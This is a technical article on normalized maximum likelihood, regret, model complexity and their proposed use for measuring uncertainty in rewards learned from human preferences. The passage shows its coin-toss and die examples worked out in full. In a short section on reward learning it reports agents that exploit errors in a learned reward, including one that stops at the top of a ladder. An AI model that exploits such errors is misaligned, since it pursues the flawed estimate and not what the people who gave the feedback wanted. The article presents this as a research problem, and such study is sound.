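# Normalized maximum likelihood as a measure of model uncertainty, and its use in learning reward functions

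## Code length, likelihood and regret

Normalized maximum likelihood (NML) is a method from statistics and information theory for turning a family of hypotheses into a single probability distribution. It scores each possible data set by the probability it gets from the hypothesis that fits it best, then rescales the scores so that they add up to one. Shtarkov published the distribution in 1987 as the solution to a data compression problem, and the information theorist Jorma Rissanen later made it central to minimum description length, a theory of learning. Machine-learning researchers have since adapted it to predict one new label at a time. The adapted version gives the possible labels more equal probabilities when the data do not settle the answer, which is why some researchers have proposed using it for rewards that a system learns from data.

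### A coin and its best explanation

A *model class* is a set of probability distributions, one for each setting of the parameters, that someone offers as possible explanations of the data. The simplest useful example describes a coin. It has one parameter, θ, the chance of heads, and its members are all the coins from θ = 0 to θ = 1. Suppose ten tosses come out as

H H T H H H T H T H.

A coin with parameter θ gives this exact sequence the probability $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$. For a fair coin that is 1/1024, or about 0.001. The probability is highest, about 0.0022, at θ = 0.7, the frequency of heads in the data. *Maximum likelihood* means choosing the member of the class that gives the data the highest probability. For coins, this is always the one whose θ equals the observed frequency of heads.

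A wider class lets the chance of heads depend on the previous toss. It has three parameters: the chance of heads on the first toss, after a head, and after a tail. The class still includes every ordinary coin, because the three parameters can be equal. In the sequence above, the first toss is a head, a head follows every tail, and heads and tails follow a head equally often, so the best setting is 1, ½ and 1. This setting gives the data probability 1/64, about seven times the probability under the best ordinary coin. If the class is widened until each toss may depend on everything before it, some member gives this sequence probability 1.

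This happens even when the tosses have no real pattern. A larger class can always match the fit of a smaller class inside it, because it contains the smaller class's best member. Grünwald and Roos (2019) conclude in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that anyone who compares nested classes by their best fit will pick the largest one except on very special data. This is *overfitting*, and it leads to poor predictions on new data. A member fitted exactly to ten tosses does not help predict the eleventh. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates the same problem in curve fitting. Some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes exactly through any n points, but it is typically far from further points from the same source.

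### Probabilities as code lengths

The minimum description length approach to overfitting relies on a correspondence between probabilities and the lengths of codewords. For example, a code might represent a as 0, b as 10 and c as 11. This is a *prefix code*, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so 01011 can only mean "abc" and the message needs no separators. If the codeword for c were 01 instead, 010 could mean either "ab" or "ca".

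Short codewords are scarce. A one-bit codeword uses up half of all the binary strings that could follow, because no other codeword may start with the same bit, and a two-bit codeword uses up a quarter. The shares cannot exceed the whole. This is the *Kraft inequality*: in any prefix code the lengths L satisfy

$$\sum_z 2^{-L(z)} \le 1,$$

and for any whole-number lengths that satisfy it, a prefix code exists. The code above has lengths 1, 2 and 2, and ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1. Three one-bit codewords would need 3/2.

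Non-negative numbers that sum to one are probabilities, so the lengths 1, 2, 2 correspond to probabilities ½, ¼, ¼. In general, an outcome of probability p corresponds to a codeword of $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is rarely a whole number, but rounding up adds at most one bit to a long sequence encoded in one piece, which researchers ignore. Using a code does not commit anyone to believing that the data came from the matching distribution.

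Encoding the ten tosses takes 10 bits with the fair coin, 8.8 with the best coin, 6 with the best three-parameter explanation, and 0 with the memorising one. The last figure is 0 only because the code was chosen after the data were seen. Grünwald shows by counting strings that a code fixed in advance has less than a one-in-a-million chance of compressing fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits.

### Log loss and regret

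Code length also works as a score for forecasts. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of heads before each toss. The *log loss* on that toss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A fifty-fifty forecast has a loss of 1 bit, while a 90 per cent forecast has a loss of 0.15 bits if it comes true and 3.3 bits if it does not. Probabilities of successive tosses multiply, so their logarithms add, and the total log loss over a sequence equals the sequence's code length. Grünwald and Roos stress that every distribution over sequences defines a way of forecasting one step at a time, and vice versa.

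*Regret* is the extra code length a forecaster pays compared with the best member of the model class chosen in hindsight. Writing $\bar p$ for the forecaster's distribution and $x^n$ for the sequence of n outcomes,

$$\text{regret}(\bar p, x^n) = -\log \bar p(x^n) - \min_\theta \left[-\log p_\theta(x^n)\right].$$

On the ten tosses above, someone who always forecasts one half has a regret of 10 − 8.8 = 1.2 bits. Grünwald and Roos give an example of a rule that learns from the tosses. It sets the chance of heads on the next toss to the number of heads so far plus ½, divided by the number of tosses so far plus 1. On the same sequence this rule needs 10.8 bits, a regret of 2.0, so it does slightly worse than the fixed forecast. But if all ten tosses come up heads, the best coin in hindsight (θ = 1) needs no bits, the fixed forecast needs 10, and the learning rule needs 2.5. The learning rule's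 regret is at most 2.5 bits on any sequence of ten tosses.

No forecaster can have zero regret on every sequence, even when the sequence is a single coin toss. The best coin in hindsight is the one that gave probability 1 to the side that came up. To match it whichever way the toss lands, a forecaster would have to give heads and tails probability 1 each, but the two probabilities must sum to 1.

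### The shortest description

In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, Rissanen (1978) proposed using code length for inference, by choosing the model that gives the shortest description of the data. The number of digits needed to write down a time series depends on the model assumed to have generated it, and minimising that number determines both the model's structure and its parameter values. In the encyclopedia entry *Minimum Description Length Principle*, Roos defines the principle to require that the description also account for the complexity of the model itself, which guards against overfitting.

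The 1978 version used a *two-part code*. The first part names a hypothesis, the second encodes the data using that hypothesis, and the best hypothesis is the one with the shortest total length. If each parameter in the ten-toss example can take one of eleven values (0, 0.1 and so on up to 1), naming a value takes $\log_2 11 \approx 3.5$ bits. Ignoring the one or two bits needed to say which class is in use, the total is 10 bits for the fair coin, which has no parameter to name, 3.5 + 8.8 = 12.3 bits for the best-fitting biased coin, and 10.4 + 6 = 16.4 bits for the three-parameter explanation. The extra parameters improve the fit but increase the total, so ten tosses give no reason to abandon the fair coin. A thousand tosses with 700 heads would, because the biased coin then takes about 885 bits, compared with 1,000 for the fair coin.

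In the 1960s, before Rissanen developed his method, Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each studied the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given sequence. No program can compute this length in general. Wallace and Boulton published a closely related method, minimum message length, in 1968. In his history, Grünwald names Kolmogorov's work and Akaike's 1973 criterion for choosing between models as Rissanen's direct inspirations. Rissanen's philosophy was more radical than his technique. He declined to assume that any distribution had generated the data, and in a 1989 passage that Grünwald quotes, he wrote that deductions from such an assumption "may be entertaining but quite irrelevant to the task at hand".

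The weakness of the two-part code is its first part, because the length of a hypothesis's description depends on the code chosen. Using 101 values of θ instead of eleven lengthens the first part from 3.5 bits to 6.7, and nothing in the data favours either grid, so the method risks becoming arbitrary. Rissanen's later work avoided this problem by encoding the data in one part, with a single distribution representing the whole class, and in 1996 he adopted Shtarkov's distribution for this purpose.

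### Two ways of not knowing

Uncertainty is *epistemic* when it comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and *aleatoric* when it comes from randomness in the outcome itself. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, although a dictionary would show that *kichwa* means "head", while nothing can settle the coin toss in advance. A single probability does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, since a coin with 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses and a coin that nobody has ever tossed may both get a forecast of one half.

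Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a counterexample to a common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. All the training data come from region 0, where every label is a fair coin toss. In a second region, region 1, every label equals one hidden bit, which has no influence on region 0. A learner's uncertainty about a label in region 1 is entirely epistemic, but a million more examples from region 0 would not reduce it, while one example from region 1 would remove it. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on where the new data come from.

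Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also harder to measure separately than to define. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites results in which estimates of aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimates of epistemic uncertainty did, even though unfamiliarity is epistemic by definition. A method meant to measure epistemic uncertainty therefore needs testing to check that it does.

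### Rewards that come from data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A *reward function* specifies how much reward the agent receives. One is easy to write for chess, where Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, assigns 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to all others. Reward functions for most tasks are harder to write. For example, nobody can list how much every arrangement of a kitchen is worth to the person who asked a robot to tidy it.

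Researchers often fit the reward function to data, either examples of the finished task or people's judgements of which behaviour is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short stretches of behaviour and learned a reward from their choices. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agents' interactions with the environment, and the agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movement without access to the true reward. About an hour of human time was enough to train some new behaviours.

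A reward learned this way is an estimate, and an agent that maximises it can end up exploiting its errors. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives an example with two actions. The first has a slightly higher estimated reward than the second, but its estimate is much more uncertain. An agent that looks only at the estimates picks the first action every time, even though the difference may well be noise. The problem gets worse with thousands of actions, because the action with the highest estimate tends to be one whose reward has been greatly overestimated.

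Training also moves the agent's behaviour away from the behaviour in the data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this for language models, where the reward is learned from data on the model's initial behaviour but is then used to score behaviour that keeps changing during training. In the extreme case, this is Young's region 1, where more judgements of the old behaviour would not help.

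*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes a cautious response, which is to replace the estimated reward $\hat r$ with $\hat r - \lambda s$, where $s$ is an uncertainty score and $\lambda$ is its weight. Van Roy suggests asking people for more information while the agent is acting, whenever uncertainty about the reward creates a large risk. Both approaches need a number that is large where the data leave the reward uncertain. Such a number would not reveal every error in the learned reward. Van Roy describes an agent that played Montezuma's Revenge with a reward learned from people's choices. It climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stopped at the top. He attributes this to the learned reward treating progress towards the key, which people had preferred, as a goal in itself. That is an error in modelling people's choices, and more choices of the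 same kind might only have confirmed it.

### One distribution for a whole class

Maximum likelihood alone does not measure the uncertainty in a prediction, because it keeps one member of the model class and discards the others, even those that fit the data almost as well but predict something different. Capturing that disagreement requires a distribution that represents the whole class. A Bayesian would average the members using weights chosen before seeing the data. Shtarkov's approach chooses the single distribution whose worst-case regret over all sequences is smallest. It requires no weights and does not assume that a true source generated the data.

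$$\min_{\bar p}\ \max_{x^n}\ \text{regret}(\bar p, x^n)$$

For ten coin tosses, the forecaster who always predicts one half scores 10 bits on this test, and the one who learns scores 2.5 bits. NML achieves the lowest possible score.

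## How the normalized maximum likelihood distribution is built

The recipe for NML has four steps. List every data set of a given size that could occur. For each one, find its maximum likelihood, which is the probability it gets from the best-fitting member of the model class. Add up all these maximum likelihoods, then divide each of them by the total. For sequences of length n, the result is

$$p_{\text{NML}}(x^n) = \frac{\max_\theta p_\theta(x^n)}{C_n}, \qquad C_n = \sum_{y^n} \max_\theta p_\theta(y^n).$$

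The sum $C_n$ runs over every sequence $y^n$ of length n, including those that did not occur. Each sequence has its own best-fitting θ, so the numerators for two sequences may come from different members of the class.

### Two coin tosses

Two coin tosses can come out as HH, HT, TH or TT. The coin that fits HH best always lands heads, and it gives HH probability 1. The coin that fits TT best always lands tails, and it gives TT probability 1. For HT and TH the best coin is the fair one, which gives each of them ¼. These four maximum likelihoods add up to 2.5, so they don't form a probability distribution. Dividing each by 2.5 gives probabilities of 0.4 for HH and TT and 0.1 for HT and TH.

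The regret is now the same for every outcome. For HH, the code length is $-\log_2 0.4 = 1.32$ bits under NML and 0 under the best coin. For HT, it is 3.32 bits under NML and 2 under the best coin. The difference in both cases is $\log_2 2.5 = 1.32$ bits.

A Bayesian with a uniform prior instead averages over the coins, giving every θ equal weight. HH then has probability $\int_0^1 \theta^2\,d\theta = 1/3$, and HT has $\int_0^1 \theta(1-\theta)\,d\theta = 1/6$. This mixture has lower regret than NML on HT and TH, but its regret on HH and TT is 1.585 bits, so its worst case is worse. The table also includes the two forecasters from the ten-toss example, the fixed forecast of one half and the learning rule, here called the "add ½" rule.

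| Forecaster | Probability of HH (or TT) | Regret on HH (or TT) | Probability of HT (or TH) | Regret on HT (or TH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NML | 0.400 | 1.32 bits | 0.100 | 1.32 bits |
| "Add ½" rule | 0.375 | 1.42 bits | 0.125 | 1.00 bit |
| Mixture with uniform prior | 0.333 | 1.585 bits | 0.167 | 0.585 bits |
| Always one half | 0.250 | 2.00 bits | 0.250 | 0 bits |

If NML is used to forecast one toss at a time, it gives heads probability ½ on the first toss, then gives probability 0.8 to the second toss matching the first. No single coin behaves like this, because a coin's tosses are independent. Kontkanen (2009) points out in *Computationally Efficient Methods for MDL-Optimal Density Estimation and Data Clustering* that the NML distribution typically lies outside the model class it represents.

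### Why no other distribution does better

Shtarkov's theorem states that NML has the smallest possible worst-case regret, and that no other distribution matches it. The proof is short. Write $m(x^n)$ for the maximum likelihood of a sequence. The regret of NML on that sequence is

$$-\log\frac{m(x^n)}{C_n} + \log m(x^n) = \log C_n.$$

The maximum likelihood cancels, so the regret is $\log C_n$ on every sequence. In *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation*, Barron, Roos and Watanabe (2014) call a distribution with constant regret an equaliser rule.

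Any distribution q that differs from NML must give some sequence less probability than NML does, because the probabilities of both distributions sum to 1. On that sequence, q has a longer code length than NML, but both are compared with the same best member of the class. The regret of q on that sequence is therefore greater than $\log C_n$, and so is its worst-case regret. In the two-toss example, the uniform mixture raises the probabilities of HT and TH from 0.1 to 0.167, so it must lower those of HH and TT.

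The same constant also follows from the Kraft inequality. Coding each sequence with the best coin in hindsight would give code lengths of 0, 2, 2 and 0 bits. Their shares of the available strings would add up to 1 + ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 2.5, but the limit is 1. *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (Suzuki, Fukuzawa and Yamanishi, 2024) defines the model complexity as the smallest constant that, when added to every hindsight code length, makes the lengths satisfy the inequality. Here it is 1.32 bits. The two-part code with eleven values of θ instead adds 3.46 bits to every length, so its shares sum to only 2.5/11, or 0.23, and more than three quarters of the available strings go unused.

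### What the theorem requires

The cancellation in the proof depends on log loss, under which regret is the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities. With squared loss, for example, a forecaster's total loss does not correspond to the probability of the whole sequence, so the argument fails. Log loss also differs from squared loss in how regret relates to covering numbers, a standard measure of class size that counts how many forecasters it takes to approximate every member. Liu, Attias and Roy (2024) note in *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* that a sequential version of these numbers gives tight results for absolute and squared loss but does not by itself determine the smallest worst-case regret under log loss.

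The model class must also stay fixed while the data come in, because every NML probability depends on it. For each of the four two-toss sequences, the three-parameter class from the ten-toss example has a member that gives that sequence probability 1. These probabilities sum to 4, so NML gives each sequence ¼, as the fair coin does. Finally, the sum must be finite. *Minimum Description Length Principle for Maximum Entropy Model Selection* (Pandey and Dukkipati, 2012) includes this condition in its statement of the theorem, and some common classes for continuous data do not meet it.

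Because the worst case covers every sequence, the proof doesn't assume a true source for the data. Grünwald and Roos count this among the reasons NML is the most robust choice of a single distribution for a class. But the guarantee is only relative to the best distribution in the class. If the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, even the best coin needs one bit per toss, and NML needs slightly more, although the pattern is obvious.

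### Computing the sum

Following the recipe literally soon becomes impossible. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, and a hundred tosses have more than $10^{30}$. For coins there is an easy shortcut, because the maximum likelihood depends only on the number of heads, h. Grouping the sequences by h gives

$$C_n = \sum_{h=0}^{n} \binom{n}{h}\left(\frac{h}{n}\right)^{h}\left(\frac{n-h}{n}\right)^{n-h},$$

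which has 11 terms for ten tosses and comes to 4.66.

The worst-case regret for ten tosses is therefore $\log_2 4.66 = 2.22$ bits, a little below the 2.5 of the "add ½" rule. NML can still give a longer code on a particular sequence. For the original ten tosses, with seven heads, its code length is 8.8 + 2.2 = 11.0 bits, more than with either the "add ½" rule or the fixed forecast.

A die needs more than one count. If each outcome can take K values, and $h_k$ is the number of times value k appears, the sum becomes

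$$C(K,n) = \sum_{h_1+\cdots+h_K=n} \frac{n!}{h_1!\cdots h_K!}\prod_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{h_k}{n}\right)^{h_k}.$$

Ten rolls of a six-sided die have about 60 million possible sequences but only 3,003 possible sets of counts. That is manageable, but the number of sets grows quickly with K. In 2007, Kontkanen and Myllymäki published a recurrence that avoids listing them:

$$C(K+2,n) = C(K+1,n) + \frac{n}{K}\,C(K,n).$$

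For ten rolls, the calculation starts from C(1,10) = 1, because a one-sided die can produce only one sequence, and from the coin's value, C(2,10) = 4.66. The value for a three-sided die is then 4.66 + (10/1) × 1 = 14.66, and for a four-sided die it is 14.66 + (10/2) × 4.66 = 37.96. Two more steps give 86.83 for five sides and 181.73 for six, so an ordinary die takes four additions once the coin's sum is known.

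Like Kontkanen and Myllymäki's own proof, a short derivation uses generating functions, which store the sums for all n in a single power series. Let

$$B(z)=\sum_{n\ge 0}\frac{n^n}{n!}z^n,$$

with $0^0 = 1$. Multiplying K copies of B combines the counts in the same way as the grouped formula, so the coefficient of $z^n$ in $B^K$ is $\frac{n^n}{n!}C(K,n)$. The series satisfies $zB' = B^3 - B^2$. It follows that $z\,(B^K)' = K\,(B^{K+2} - B^{K+1})$, and comparing the coefficients of $z^n$ on the two sides gives

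$$n\,C(K,n) = K\left[C(K+2,n) - C(K+1,n)\right],$$

which rearranges to the recurrence.

This method's running time grows in proportion to n + K. The first practical algorithm, from 2003, split the data into two groups of outcomes and combined their sums, and its running time grew with the square of n. In *A Fast Normalized Maximum Likelihood Algorithm for Multinomial Data*, Kontkanen and Myllymäki sped this up with the fast Fourier transform. Kontkanen later doubted the value of that improvement because rounding errors easily ruin the result, a problem the recurrence does not have.

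Even the coin's sum can be computed faster. Mononen and Myllymäki, in *Computing the Multinomial Stochastic Complexity in Sub-Linear Time*, use the fact that $C(2,n)$ equals the answer to a version of the birthday problem, the average number of people needed until two share a birthday in a year of n days. For a ten-day year, the average is 4.66. The terms of the birthday sum shrink so fast that for a million tosses, fewer than 6,000 of them give seven correct digits.

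Exact computation is hard outside such simple classes. Kontkanen gives an exact method for naive Bayes models, in which several observed variables are independent given the value of one other variable, and the method's running time grows with the square of the sample size. For most other models, no fast exact method exists.

For continuous data, the sum becomes an integral over all possible data sets, which has 200 dimensions for a hundred points in the plane. A common alternative is to integrate over the possible values of the maximum likelihood estimate, which has only as many dimensions as the model has parameters. Researchers used this method for continuous data without a valid proof until Suzuki and colleagues supplied one. *Exact Calculation of Normalized Maximum Likelihood Code Length Using Fourier Analysis* (Suzuki and Yamanishi, 2018) derives an exact formula for exponential families,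 a large group of model classes that includes the normal and gamma distributions.

### Forecasting from a distribution over whole sequences

Computing $C_n$ is enough to find the code length of a finished data set. Forecasting the next toss also requires adding up the NML probabilities of every way the sequence could continue until toss n. Barron and colleagues found a way to avoid this sum when the maximum likelihood depends only on a summary of the data with finitely many values, such as the number of heads. They write NML as a weighted mixture of a few members of the class. For two coin tosses, the mixture is 30 per cent a coin that always lands tails, 40 per cent a fair coin and 30 per cent a coin that always lands heads. HH then has probability 0.4 × ¼ + 0.3 = 0.4, which matches its NML probability. Forecasting from the mixture takes little computation, since each coin's forecast is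 easy to calculate.

This looks like a Bayesian mixture, but some of the weights may be negative. With evenly spaced values of θ, negative weights appear once there are ten or more tosses. For coins, a better choice of θ values can avoid them, but Barron and colleagues construct a class of three distributions over three outcomes for which the only weights that work are −2/3, −2/3 and 7/3. NML therefore cannot, in general, be treated as Bayesian averaging over the same class with some prior. The negative weights are a device for calculation, and the probabilities of actual outcomes are never negative.

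### The sample size problem

The weights in these mixtures usually depend on n, which leads to the main objection to forecasting with NML: the probability it gives to the first few tosses can change with the total number of tosses. For two tosses, NML gives HH a probability of 0.4. For three tosses the sum is 2.89, and NML gives HHH a probability of 0.346 and HHT 0.051, so the probability that the first two tosses are HH is 0.397.

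The forecast for the second toss depends on how many tosses will follow it. After a first head, NML gives a second head probability 0.800 if there are two tosses in all, 0.795 if there are three and 0.780 if there are ten. As the total number of tosses, n, grows, this probability falls towards 0.75, which is the forecast of the "add ½" rule. NML therefore usually doesn't define a *random process*, whose probabilities must agree across all lengths. A forecaster who knows n can still use NML, so Rissanen and Roos go too far when they conclude, in *Conditional NML Universal Models*, that it is unusable for prediction. Someone who compresses a file or compares model classes on a finished data set always knows n, but someone who forecasts a stream of data usually does not.

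For streams of data, Roos and Rissanen study *sequential NML* in *On Sequentially Normalized Maximum Likelihood Models*. This method treats every toss as if it were the last. After HH, for example, it compares the maximum likelihood of HHH, which is 1, with that of HHT, which is 4/27, and gives heads a probability of 1/(1 + 4/27) = 0.87. Sequential NML defines a random process and is much easier to compute. However, *Extendable MDL* (2013) notes that its performance generally depends on the order of the observations. For example, sequential NML gives HHT probability 0.052 but THH probability 0.050, even though every coin gives the two sequences equal probability.

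Ignoring the future in this way adds little regret for exponential families. *Horizon-Independent Optimal Prediction with Log-Loss in Exponential Families* (Bartlett, Grünwald and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier work showing that the regret of sequential NML stays within a constant of the minimum for these families. The paper also shows that, among exponential families with one parameter, the extra regret is exactly zero essentially only for the normal, the gamma and the less familiar Tweedie 3/2, along with families that a change of variable turns into one of these. In all three the NML sum is infinite, so optimality refers to regret after the first few observations. Every one-parameter exponential family for which plain NML exists therefore has forecasts that depend on n, and choosing a more convenient one does not remove the objection.

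Another option is a Bayesian mixture that ignores n, such as the "add ½" rule. This rule corresponds to the Jeffreys prior, a standard prior that for coins puts extra weight near θ = 0 and θ = 1. Its worst-case regret exceeds NML's by 0.28 bits at ten tosses, and the excess approaches half a bit as n grows. Watanabe and Roos (2015), in *Achievability of Asymptotic Minimax Regret by Horizon-Dependent and Horizon-Independent Strategies*, proved that for coins and dice, no rule that ignores n can make the excess approach zero as n grows.

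A rough idea of n is enough to do better. Watanabe, Roos and Myllymäki, in *Achievability of Asymptotic Minimax Regret in Online and Batch Prediction*, replace the ½ in the rule with

$$\alpha_n = \frac12 - \frac{\ln 2}{2\ln n}$$

and the 1 in its denominator with twice this amount. For ten tosses $\alpha_n$ is about 0.35 and the worst-case regret is 2.37 bits, roughly halfway between the original rule and NML. They proved that the remaining excess goes to zero as n grows.

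For coins, then, the objection concerns exact optimality more than practice. Half a bit is negligible next to the thousand bits needed to encode a thousand fair tosses. The excess of the Jeffreys prior is larger when there are more possible outcomes, and it approaches 2.5 bits for a six-sided die. Watanabe and colleagues also warn that small differences can matter. They cite experiments in which slight changes to a prior of this kind significantly affected which network of dependencies between variables a learning method selected.

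When each outcome comes with an input, as a label comes with a photograph, NML sums over all the ways of labelling a given list of inputs. The forecaster must therefore know all the inputs in advance. Under that condition, NML is still the unique best choice in the worst case, according to *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025). If the inputs arrive one at a time and may depend on earlier outcomes, plain NML no longer applies, but Liu, Attias and Roy developed a contextual version with a similar guarantee. Neither problem arises when only one label is missing and its input is already known.

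## Model complexity and uncertainty between hypotheses

The model complexity, $\log C_n$, is NML's regret on every data set, and it also measures the size of the model class. There are infinitely many possible coins between θ = 0 and θ = 1, but a coin with θ = 0.70 can barely be distinguished from one with θ = 0.71 after ten tosses. $C_n$ is roughly the number of members of the class that can be distinguished with a sample of size n.

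### Counting distinguishable members

For a class with finitely many members, the count comes from a short rearrangement. Sort the possible data sets by the member that fits them best, breaking ties either way. Each data set adds to the sum the probability it gets from that member. The data sets sorted under member j therefore add up to the probability that data from j will fit j best. This is 1 if the data always identify j, and less if they sometimes point to another member. With M members,

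$$C_n = M - \sum_{j=1}^{M} P_j(\text{some other member fits best}).$$

For a class of two coins, with θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.6, the sum for a single toss is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, because each coin lands on the side that favours the other 40 per cent of the time. The sum rises to 1.47 for ten tosses and 1.96 for a hundred, by which point the coin that fits the data better is nearly always the one that was tossed.

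The sum for the class of all coins has no such ceiling. It is 2.5 for two tosses, 4.66 for ten, 13.2 for a hundred and 40.3 for a thousand. Quadrupling the number of tosses roughly doubles the sum, because the observed frequency of heads typically misses θ by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and coins closer together than that are hard to tell apart. *Initial Cluster Analysis*, which describes a test for 1s that bunch near the start of a binary sequence, similarly defines complexity as the logarithm of the number of "effectively independent" theories in a class.

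### The formula for large samples

With continuous parameters, the count needs a measure of how easily data distinguish neighbouring members. *Fisher information* is that measure. For one parameter it is the expected curvature of the log-probability of a single observation,

$$I(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\!\left[\frac{d^2}{d\theta^2}\ln p_\theta(x)\right].$$

Where the Fisher information I(θ) is large, a small change in θ makes the fit much worse. For a coin, $I(\theta) = 1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, which is 4 at θ = 0.5 and about 11 at θ = 0.9. With k parameters, I(θ) is a k × k matrix of second derivatives. Balasubramanian (1996), in *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor For Inference of Parametric Distributions*, used the theory of hypothesis testing to argue that Fisher information is the natural measure of distance between distributions. By this measure, the distance from θ = 0.9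 to θ = 1 is about three times the distance from 0.5 to 0.6. Relabelling the parameters, for example by using the odds of heads instead of θ, doesn't change the distances.

The volume of a whole class, measured this way, is the integral of $\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}$ over its parameters. For large samples and sufficiently regular classes,

$$\log C_n = \frac{k}{2}\log\frac{n}{2\pi} + \log\int\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}\,d\theta + o(1),$$

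where o(1) stands for a remainder that goes to zero as n grows. Dowty (2015), in *Higher-order asymptotics for the parametric complexity*, credits the result to Clarke and Barron, who proved it for independent observations from a single distribution, and to Rissanen, who extended it in 1996. Without the logarithms, it says that $C_n$ is about the number of cells with sides of length $\sqrt{2\pi/n}$ that fit into the class.

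The coin class has volume π. At ten tosses the cells have length 0.79, so the formula gives 3.96. The exact sum is 4.66, so the formula underestimates the complexity by 0.23 bits. Grünwald and Roos omit the logarithm in front of the integral, which must be a misprint. In natural logarithms, their version gives a complexity of 3.37 for ten tosses, while the exact value is 1.54. Dowty and *Spherical Minimum Description Length* both include the logarithm, and their version gives 1.38.

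The first term depends only on the number of parameters and the sample size. It is close to the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, (k/2) log n, which statisticians often use to compare models. The second term depends on the form of the class. The class of coins with θ between 0.4 and 0.6 has one parameter, like the class of all coins, but its volume is 0.40 instead of 3.14, which makes it about 3 bits less complex for large samples. *The Stochastic Complexity of Spin Models* finds that models of interacting on-off variables can also differ in complexity when they have the same number of parameters. The difference depends on how the interactions are arranged, not on how many variables each one involves.

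The second term doesn't grow with n, so it matters most in small samples, which is also where the formula is least reliable. For the narrow class of coins at ten tosses, the formula gives a sum of 0.51, while the exact sum is 1.51. The sum can't be below 1, because the best-fitting member gives each outcome at least as much probability as any fixed member does, and a fixed member's probabilities add up to 1. For ten rolls of a six-sided die, the formula gives 49.5 and the exact sum is 181.7, an error of 1.9 bits.

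Dowty derived correction terms that shrink as 1/n, 1/n² and so on, and they improved the approximation in tests on normal data for which he could compute the exact value. His proof doesn't cover coins or dice, but the exact value can be computed quickly for these. The uncorrected formula is still used. For example, *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) applies it to normal models with an unknown mean.

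### Weights between model classes

Complexity depends on the model class and the sample size, but not on the data observed. For ten tosses it is 2.22 bits whether seven or all ten are heads, so it doesn't measure how much uncertainty remains after seeing a particular data set. NML also differs from a Bayesian *posterior*, which is a distribution over parameter values given the data. NML assigns probabilities to data sets, such as 0.4 to HH, but gives no probability that θ lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

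Uncertainty between hypotheses appears when someone compares several classes. Grünwald and Roos give each class γ an initial weight π(γ) and choose the class with the smallest

$$-\log\pi(\gamma) - \log p_{\text{NML},\gamma}(x^n).$$

The second part is the code length of the data under NML, which equals the code length under the best member of the class plus the model complexity. Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998) call it the *stochastic complexity* of the data in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*. Choosing the class with the smallest total of the two parts is the same as choosing the class with the largest product of initial weight and NML probability. Rescaling these products to add up to one gives each class a final weight.

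Suppose ten tosses produce eight heads, and the two candidates are the fair coin alone and the class of all coins. The code length is 10 bits under the fair coin. It is 7.22 bits under the best coin in hindsight, θ = 0.8, and adding the complexity of 2.22 gives 9.44 bits for the class of all coins, which is 0.56 bits shorter than the fair coin's code. If both candidates start with weight ½, the fair coin ends with about 0.40 and the class of all coins with about 0.60. With seven heads, the code length for the class of all coins is 11.03 bits, so the fair coin has the shorter code and ends with a weight of about 0.67.

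A difference of 0.56 bits is weak evidence. Grünwald and Roos cite an inequality by which, if the fair coin is the true source, a rival code fixed in advance saves K bits or more with probability at most $2^{-K}$. For 0.56 bits this bound is 68 per cent. The actual probability that a fair coin lands on the same side at least eight times is 11 per cent.

The three-parameter class, in which the chance of heads depends on the previous toss, shows how much the choice of code can matter. Its normalising sum for ten tosses is 17.7, or 4.15 bits. Its best member needs 6 bits for the original sequence, HHTHHHTHTH, for a total of 10.15. The fair coin needs 10 bits and the class of all coins 11.03, so equal initial weights become 0.42 for the fair coin, 0.20 for the class of all coins and 0.38 for the three-parameter class. Under the two-part code with eleven values per parameter, the three-parameter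 explanation needed 16.4 bits, 6.4 more than the fair coin, and most of that gap came from the code used for the parameters.

Equal initial weights are reasonable for a handful of classes but not for a very large number of them. Someone could put every distribution in a class of its own, including the one that gives probability 1 to the observed data. Each class would then have complexity zero, and only the initial weights would stand in the way of overfitting. Grünwald and Roos describe a code for a common case, choosing which of m variables help to predict an outcome. It first states how many variables the model uses and then which ones, at a cost of

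$$\log_2(m+1) + \log_2\binom{m}{k}$$

bits for k variables. With 100 candidates, naming three variables takes 24 bits and naming fifty takes 103.

### How close NML comes to Bayes

The final weights follow the same rule as Bayesian weights between models. The difference lies in the probability that each class gives to the data. A Bayesian averages the members using a prior density w(θ). For large samples from an exponential family, Grünwald and Roos give the regret of this average as

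$$\frac{k}{2}\log\frac{n}{2\pi} + \log\frac{\sqrt{\det I(\hat\theta)}}{w(\hat\theta)} + o(1),$$

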